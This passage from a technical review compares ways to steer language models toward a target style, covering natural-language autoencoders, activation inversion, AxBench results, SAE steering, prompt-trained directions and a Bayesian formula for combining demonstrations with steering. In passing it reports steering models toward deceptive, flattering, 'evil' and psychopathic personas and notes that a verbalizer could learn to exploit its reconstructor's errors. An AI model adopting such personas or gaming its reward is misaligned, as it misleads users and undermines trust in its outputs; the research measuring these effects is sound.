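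Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained a small NLA on Qwen3-1.7B by the same method. He measured its accuracy by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − Σ‖*û*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ‖² / Σ‖*u*ⱼ − *ū*‖²,

where *u*ⱼ is an activation scaled to length 1, *û*ⱼ is its reconstruction, scaled in the same way, and *ū* is the average of the *u*ⱼ. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. His NLA scored 0.632 on web and chat text but only 0.304 on text in which the model was reasoning about a problem. The original NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

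Even at these higher scores, the explanation misses 20 to 40 percent of the variance. A subtle style may be in that missing part, just as it may be in the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

Explanations can also contain invented details. In one of Vitenko's examples, the model had just found a contradiction in its own calculation. The explanation described this correctly but quoted a sentence that was not in the text. The quotation was close in meaning to what the model had written, so it may have helped the reconstructor. A user should therefore trust the gist of an explanation more than its details.

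### Steering by editing an explanation

Because the reconstructor turns words into activations, an NLA can also build a steering vector from an edited description. Vitenko wanted to stop a reasoning model from repeatedly doubting its work. He took 35 points in one solution where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But" and had the verbalizer explain each activation. The last paragraph of an explanation predicts what the model will write next. He replaced it with a prediction that the calculation would continue, and computed

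*δ* = *R*(edited explanation) − *R*(original explanation),

where *R* is the reconstructor's output. He scaled the 35 differences to the same length and averaged them into one steering vector, which he added at paragraph breaks.

A single edit generally had the intended effect. At points where the model was about to write "Wait", Vitenko's edit reduced how often the next paragraph began with doubt from 96.5 to 74.2 percent, while a random vector reduced it to 94.1 percent. The opposite edit, made where the model was not about to doubt, raised the rate from 8.8 to 35.1 percent.

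The table shows what happened when he used the averaged vector on 997 math problems that the model could usually solve:

| Method | Reduction in generated text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from edited explanations | 42.9% | −0.78 points |
| Difference in means | 26.8% | −0.30 points |
| Prompt asking for concise solutions | 37.0% | −0.55 points |

The edited explanations saved the most text, but the short prompt saved almost as much. On 322 harder problems, the prompt also raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while the vector left it about the same. The vector still saved more text on those problems, at 51.0 percent compared with 32.1 percent for the prompt.

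Vitenko points out that he didn't test whether the explanations were necessary. The reconstructor might have produced an equally good vector from two generic texts written by hand, one about doubting and one about continuing. Either way, someone has to put the desired change into words, so the method can't start from examples alone.

The verbalizer might still help remove unwanted content from a vector built from examples. A user could have it explain the activations on a columnist's texts, delete any mention of local politics from the explanations, and subtract the resulting difference in the reconstructed activations from the vector. This would work only if the explanations mentioned the politics separately from the style and the reconstructor preserved that separation. Vitenko edited only predictions of doubt, so this use is untested.

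### Writing new examples from a direction

When a target is easier to show than to describe, it may make more sense to translate its direction into examples than into words. A common method is to search a large collection for the texts that activate the direction most strongly, but the collection may not contain good examples. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write the examples. They argue that a description is limited to concepts the describer has words for, and that an example avoids this limit because it only has to show the concept.

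Their model receives a direction *v* and writes a short text *x*. Its score is

*s*(*v*, *x*) = max over *t* of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*)),

where *h*ₜ(*x*) is the activation that the original model computes at token *t* of the new text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues first trained their model on pairs of directions and matching texts, then used reinforcement learning to raise this score. Anyone can check an output by running the original model on it. An NLA's reward instead comes from a trained reconstructor, and the verbalizer could learn to exploit its errors.

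The method can recover content that a text only implies. One source sentence mentioned a telegram, a ration book and letters that had stopped coming, but not war. From that sentence's final activation, the model wrote about a man who didn't come back from the war. Across 102 such passages, at least one of eight inverted texts named the unstated concept 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.0 percent for eight NLA explanations.

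De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested their method on two kinds of steering vector in Qwen3.6-27B. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 334 AxBench concepts, using 48 positive and 48 negative texts for each, and trained vectors for 119 persona behaviors. A language-model judge saw eight texts from each method and had to choose the right concept or behavior from ten descriptions:

| What the judge saw | 334 concepts | 119 behaviors |
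|---|---|---|
| Texts from activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA explanations | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Best matches from a text collection | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Outputs of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Real texts showing the target | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The differences between inversion and NLAs are within the margin of error. Both did much better than the ten-million-token text collection. For the AxBench concepts, the judge chose correctly 93.7 percent of the time when given a single inverted text, almost as often as with a single real example (95.8 percent).

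However, every target in this test had a written description, and the judge only had to pick it out of ten. That is much easier than writing a description that works as a prompt. If the choices were "islands" and nine unrelated subjects, a vague text about the sea would be enough for the judge to choose correctly. Nobody ran a plug-in evaluation on these results, so we don't know how much of each vector's steering effect the texts or explanations would reproduce.

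The same design could work without names. A judge could compare the inverted texts with held-out examples by the target columnist and with texts by nine similar writers, then choose the writer they most resemble. Reading the inverted texts would also make some flaws in the vector easy to see. If a vector meant to capture the columnist's irony produced eight earnest paragraphs about council meetings, the user would know to look for better negative examples.

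Inverted texts show what activates a direction, but the model can write something different when steered with it, as happened with some SAE features, so it helps to read steered outputs too. Inverted texts also tend to resemble one another. When a language model described SAE features from inverted texts, its descriptions covered only 38 percent of other texts that activated the features, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on a text collection.

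For 6.5 percent of the 512 SAE features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested, none of 64 attempts produced text that activated the feature. With fewer attempts, the failure rate was 29 percent for features related to lists and tables but 0.1 percent for features related to topics. If the same is true of steering vectors, the method will be better at identifying a columnist's favorite subjects in a vector than the way she arranges her material.

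## Comparing directions with descriptions and demonstrations

Most head-to-head tests compare a direction with a description, usually one the researchers had already used to generate their examples. These tests measure how directions perform against a good instruction, so they are less informative about targets for which nobody has one. Most also omit few-shot prompting.

### The AxBench comparison

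Several of the studies described earlier used the benchmark from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It has 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The negative examples were 72 of the Gemma model's default responses to other requests.

Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ten ordinary requests. For steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five of the requests and scored the best strength on the other five. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the request (*r*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

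*S* = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*),

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while an answer that ignores the request scores 0 however clearly it shows the concept.

For the prompting baseline, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction, which went before the request. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect the concept and produce it. The table gives average scores over the two layers of each model:

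| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored 50 percent higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while difference in means scored the same on both. Two small models are not enough to establish a trend.

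The same difference-in-means vectors separated texts that contained a concept from texts that did not with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.929 for a language model asked to rate the texts. Like some SAE features, they were much better at detecting a target than at making the model produce it.

The choice of negative examples may have made these vectors less effective. The positive and negative examples came from different models and were responses to different requests, so the vectors contain those differences as well as the concept.

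AxBench has a more basic limitation for example-defined targets, because each of its targets begins as a written description that both the prompt writer and the judge receive. In the gap *E* − *D* between exemplars and the best description, *D* comes from the same description that generated the exemplars. The prompting baseline also uses an instruction rather than exemplars. AxBench therefore shows that a good description beats an ordinary steering vector on these models, but it doesn't test targets for which no description exists.

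One could adapt the benchmark by hiding the description and having a language model write an instruction from the 72 positive responses. The model would probably succeed for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which is obvious after two or three responses, but a columnist's voice would be a harder test.

### Better results for sparse autoencoders

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated SAEs. On some sets of targets, their SAE features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA adapters in AxBench had, but prompting still did better. These results are more modest than the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

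Jørgensen and Hansen mainly changed how features were matched to targets. AxBench relied on labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores (the measure Arad and colleagues had proposed), and kept the 50 best matches.

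Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped the features instead of adding their directions, and used 20 requests to choose a strength for each feature. They describe the individual strengths as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose a strength for each concept. The new setup alone doesn't explain the improvement either, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the features' published labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench.

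Their selection raised scores because the labels were more accurate and the targets were easier. The easier targets also raised the scores for prompting. But they kept only pairs in which a feature closely matched a tag, so the dictionary had a suitable feature for each target they tested. Someone who wants a particular columnist's voice can't switch to a target that the dictionary covers better. Wu and colleagues had earlier kept the concepts fixed and used examples of each one to choose its best feature, and the average score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

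With the selected features, the concept ratings were nearly as high as those for prompting, so most of the remaining gap comes from answer quality. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. With an "alcohol" feature, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

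### Personality traits and public figures

AxBench combines the concept and the quality of the answer into one score, which makes it hard to see whether steering fails to produce a target or produces it at too high a cost. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, scored them separately for 50 behaviors. For each behavior, they ran Llama 3.1 8B on 20 questions with five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behavior. They computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 15. For the prompting baseline, they simply told the model who or what it was. GPT-4.1 rated how clearly each answer showed the target, from 0 to 100:

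| Type of target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The small lead on personality traits may mean little, because these ratings don't measure the quality of the answer. A clearly extraverted answer that strays from the question could get a higher trait score than a better answer. Across all targets, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers.

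Bas and Novak say the pattern arises because steering amplifies dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A vector can make the model more anxious or flattering in any answer, but playing Marie Curie requires different facts for different questions. Their explanation is plausible, since the vector adds the same numbers every time.

But they did not test the explanation, and some results don't fit it well. Writing in capital letters takes no biographical knowledge, yet steering often did worse than prompting there too. In the experiments on steering strength, archetypes and style cues peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower, which reverses part of the order in the table. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude did take on a specific identity.

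Averaging could also explain why the vector doesn't elicit facts. Suppose the prompted model mentions radium in its answer to one of the 20 questions and Paris in its answer to another. Each fact then contributes only a twentieth of its direction to the vector, while a serious tone present in every answer contributes in full. The model may have learned the facts even though the vector doesn't elicit them. Computing a separate vector for each question would test this. If a vector from answers about Curie's discoveries made the model mention radium, averaging would be the problem.

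Either way, a vector for a columnist's voice might make the text more ironic, but it can't supply anecdotes from Bailey's life that the model has never learned, so those have to be in the prompt.

### Writing preferences on new tasks

A style vector also has to work on the kind of text the user wants to write, which may not resemble the texts that produced it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown computed vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026). They collected answers to short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with instructions to show or avoid each preference. They then tuned each vector's layer and strength to express the preference as clearly as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

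Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten preferences for which steering worked best on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and third-person narration were among the ten worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for features that appear throughout the text and resemble what the models already tend to write. Rhyme matters only at the ends of lines, so a constant push at every token suits it badly.

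Many of the vectors became much weaker when applied to summaries and emails, especially summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly on both models, while the style of a tweet became more pronounced. The size of these changes is uncertain because the judge and the rating scale changed along with the task. Still, a vector computed from newspaper columns may not work in emails.

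When Subbiah and colleagues steered toward two preferences at once, the average trait score also fell, by 15.7 to 40.1 points depending on the model and method. On Llama, removing the overlap between the vectors before adding them lowered the score least, but coherence was only 56.0. Scaling the vectors to the same length and averaging them at layer 20 lowered the score by 22.7 points and kept coherence at 87.6. With four preferences, most methods no longer produced the requested traits.

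Averaging the vectors causes part of that decline. With a fixed coefficient, each of four vectors gets half the strength that each of two would get, and Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient probably has to rise with the number of traits. Their results are also for vectors that were computed separately and then averaged, a step that a single vector computed from a columnist's texts avoids.

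The study has no prompting baseline, so it doesn't show whether instructions would have worked better for the same combinations. That comparison would be easy to run because all 36 preferences have short written definitions.

### How narrow the useful range of strengths is

Tuning the strength takes many trials, and the right value for one target may be wrong for the next. Fan, Cheng and colleagues measured this on a large scale in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (June 2026). Their dataset, ASTEER, contains 1.42 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. It covers 150 concepts, 50 requests and two ways of computing the vector: difference in means, tested at 45 strengths, and the weights of a linear classifier, tested at 18. A judge model labeled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered. An answer counted as successful only if it was coherent, addressed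 the request and showed the concept.

Between 10.7 and 23.2 percent of the answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. These figures appear to average over all the strengths tried, including ones that were bound to be too weak or too strong, so they show how easily an untuned vector fails and understate what a tuned one can do. Success rose with strength at first and then fell, and the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts.

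Surface features, such as answering in capital letters or using emoji, had the lowest success rates, from 6.9 to 14.7 percent. The rates were higher for ways of conducting a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question (13.2 to 29.8 percent), and for personas, topics and overall framing (12.7 to 27.0 percent). This seems to contradict Subbiah and colleagues, who found bullet points and capitals for emphasis easy to steer, but they reported each vector at its best setting. A feature that works well only within a narrow range of strengths would do well in their study and badly in an average over all strengths.

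Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens by comparing the model's activations with and without the vector at several layers. For difference-in-means vectors, its macro-F1 on new concepts was about 0.72, where 1 means perfect prediction of all three outcomes. The team used the classifier to find good strengths without generating every answer in full. A user with an unnamed target might use such a classifier to discard strengths that are likely to ruin the text, then compare the remaining outputs with the exemplars.

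### Learning a direction from a prompt that works

If a prompt steers better than an ordinary vector, one option is to train the vector to imitate the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* describes one such method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). The researchers generate an answer with a steering prompt, then run the model on that answer twice, once after the steering prompt and once after the plain request. They subtract the activations at each token to find the changes that the prompt makes inside the model.

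These changes are large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so PSR calculates a strength from the activation *h* at each token:

*h*′ = *h* + *λ* · ReLU(*w* · *h* + *c*) · *z*,

where *z* is the direction, *λ* is the overall steering coefficient, and *w* and *c* determine the strength. If *w* · *h* + *c* is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 2*λz* at the first and nothing at the second. Training adjusts *z*, *w* and *c* until the activations resemble those under the prompt. It uses only answers in which a judge found that the prompt had worked.

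The researchers compared PSR with vectors of constant strength trained in the same way. The persona scores are averages for evil, flattering and hallucinating personas, with each method's strength set so that its text was as coherent as prompted text. The AxBench scores are for layer 20:

| Method | Personas, Llama-3.1-8B | Personas, Qwen2.5-7B | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
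| Difference in means | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

PSR at all layers beat prompting in every column, though only narrowly on Llama and Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-2B, it also made answers noticeably less relevant to the request. Much of PSR's gain over difference in means comes from training rather than from varying the strength. On Gemma-2-9B, a trained constant vector at a single layer scored nearly three times as high as difference in means and did as well as PSR at that layer. Directions can therefore do better than the low scores of ordinary steering vectors in AxBench suggest.

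A prompt and a direction can also work together. On formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7 percent of the time with a prompt alone and 93.1 percent when single-layer PSR was added, with almost no loss of coherence. Mistral-7B's compliance rose from 61.8 to 85.5 percent, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

PSR requires a prompt that already works, so it seems to help least when users have examples of a target but no good description, which is when they most need help. Users with a good description gain adjustable strength and a shorter prompt, but they could already reach the target by prompting. However, the teacher could be a prompt with demonstrations instead of an instruction. The steering prompt would contain several demonstrations and a new request, and the plain prompt would contain only the request. The paper's definition of prompt steering includes demonstrations,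 but its experiments use instructions.

If a direction were trained on answers produced by few-shot prompting, the user could keep only the successful ones. Few-shot prompting succeeded 28 percent of the time in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment on "likely" answers, and even at that rate, 1,000 answers would include about 280 to train on. The trained direction might then succeed more often than few-shot prompting did.

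Selecting the successes requires a trustworthy measure, which is hard to find for a voice. Demonstrations also encourage copying, and a direction trained on copied sentences could encode the exemplars' wording or subjects. Using different exemplars for each training answer and removing outputs that overlap too much with them should reduce this. If the demonstrations almost never work, as with the small model that Popp and colleagues prompted with abstracts, there are few successes to train on, and training directly on the author's real texts would make more sense.

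### Demonstrations as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how demonstrations and steering combine. They treat the model as if it were deciding whether a target applies. In Bayesian reasoning, one starts with prior odds and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. Each demonstration adds evidence, while steering shifts the prior odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains:

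log *o* = *b* + *am* + *γN*¹⁻ᵅ.

Here *o* is the odds of the target behavior, so its probability is *o*/(1 + *o*). The constant *b* is the log odds without steering or demonstrations, *m* is the steering coefficient, and *a* is the effect of each unit of *m*. *N* is the number of demonstrations, and *γ* scales their effect. The *α* in the exponent is between 0 and 1, so each additional demonstration has less effect than the last.

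Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 demonstrations, steered it with difference-in-means vectors of various strengths, and asked it yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement. They fitted the formula's four constants on some strengths and predicted the average behavior at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

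As an example, take the invented values *b* = −4, *a* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of *N*. The probabilities of the target are then:

| Demonstrations | No steering | Steering with *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

Without steering, the model needs 16 demonstrations to reach 50 percent. With steering, it needs four. Setting log *o* to zero gives the general formula for this crossover point,

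*N*\* = (−(*b* + *am*)/*γ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

which is (4 − *m*)² in the example. Bigelow and colleagues' predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Near such a point, a small increase in either steering or demonstrations changes the behavior a lot, so a user who combines them should raise the strength in small steps.

### When a direction can replace demonstrations

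The formula also gives an exchange rate. Adding *k* demonstrations to the *N* already in the prompt has the same effect as raising the steering coefficient by

*γ*[(*N* + *k*)¹⁻ᵅ − *N*¹⁻ᵅ]/*a*.

In the example, adding 12 demonstrations to the first 4 has the same effect as 2 units of steering, but adding 12 to the first 100 has the same effect as only 0.58 units. A direction is therefore most useful in place of later demonstrations, which take up as much of the prompt as the first ones but add less.

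How far steering can replace demonstrations depends on how strongly one can steer before the text deteriorates. If *M* is the highest usable coefficient and *L* is the log odds the user wants, steering alone is enough when *b* + *aM* is at least *L*. Combining steering with the available demonstrations may reach *L* even when neither does alone. In the example, if *M* = 2, steering alone gives 11.9 percent and 16 demonstrations alone give 50 percent, but together they give 88.1 percent. Combining them should help most with behavior that the model rarely shows by default.

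This derivation assumes that the vector and the demonstrations point to the same target. The formula allows only two possibilities, the target and everything else, but three sample emails might show brevity, friendliness or an interest in gardening. From further emails on other subjects, the model can infer that gardening is incidental. A vector computed from the first three would amplify gardening along with the other traits. A vector can strengthen a target that the examples have already made clear, but it can't replace demonstrations that establish what the target is.

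The constant *a* also depends on the exemplars. A vector computed from three emails is likely to be unstable, so each unit of steering would add little of the intended style, and the emails would be more useful in the prompt. Someone with several hundred paragraphs can use most of them to compute the vector and still put a few in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also computed vectors from prompts that contained several demonstrations. At equal length, these vectors steered less strongly than vectors from single questions, and they can't yet explain why.

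Imitating a voice also differs from answering yes or no in how far demonstrations help. According to the formula, the probability approaches 100 percent as demonstrations accumulate. In the studies of author style described earlier, however, imitation stopped improving after about five exemplars, when it was still well short of the real author. Perhaps the model had already identified the style but couldn't write it well. If so, shifting its prior with a vector wouldn't help either, and the user would need a stronger model or training on the author's texts.

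### Conditions for choosing a method

The evidence that favors prompts comes mostly from named targets. The evidence for directions on unnamed targets is more indirect. For example, author-style vectors beat short lists of adjectives on small models. Trying a description first takes little effort, and plug-in evaluation can show whether it is enough. Someone with hundreds of examples could also train a word, which beat five demonstrations on the target that was hardest to detect.

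The table is for users choosing where to start. When the conditions conflict, access to activations takes priority, because users can't add a vector without it.

| Condition | Start with a description or demonstrations | Try a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exemplars | There are only a few, so all of them fit in the prompt | There are dozens or hundreds, with matched negative examples and some exemplars left for scoring |
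| Model strength | The model follows detailed instructions and can infer a pattern from examples | The model is small and fails on prompts that a stronger model can use |
| Whether a name exists | A name or short description already produces the target | Revised descriptions keep failing, and the exemplars clearly share a quality |
| One trait or many | The target combines several traits, changes with the subject or depends on facts | One trait runs through the whole text, or the exemplars show the same mixture throughout |
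| Access to activations | The user can send the model only text | The user runs an open model or a service that allows steering |
| Tolerance for lost quality | Every answer has to be accurate and relevant | The user can tune the strength and discard bad outputs |
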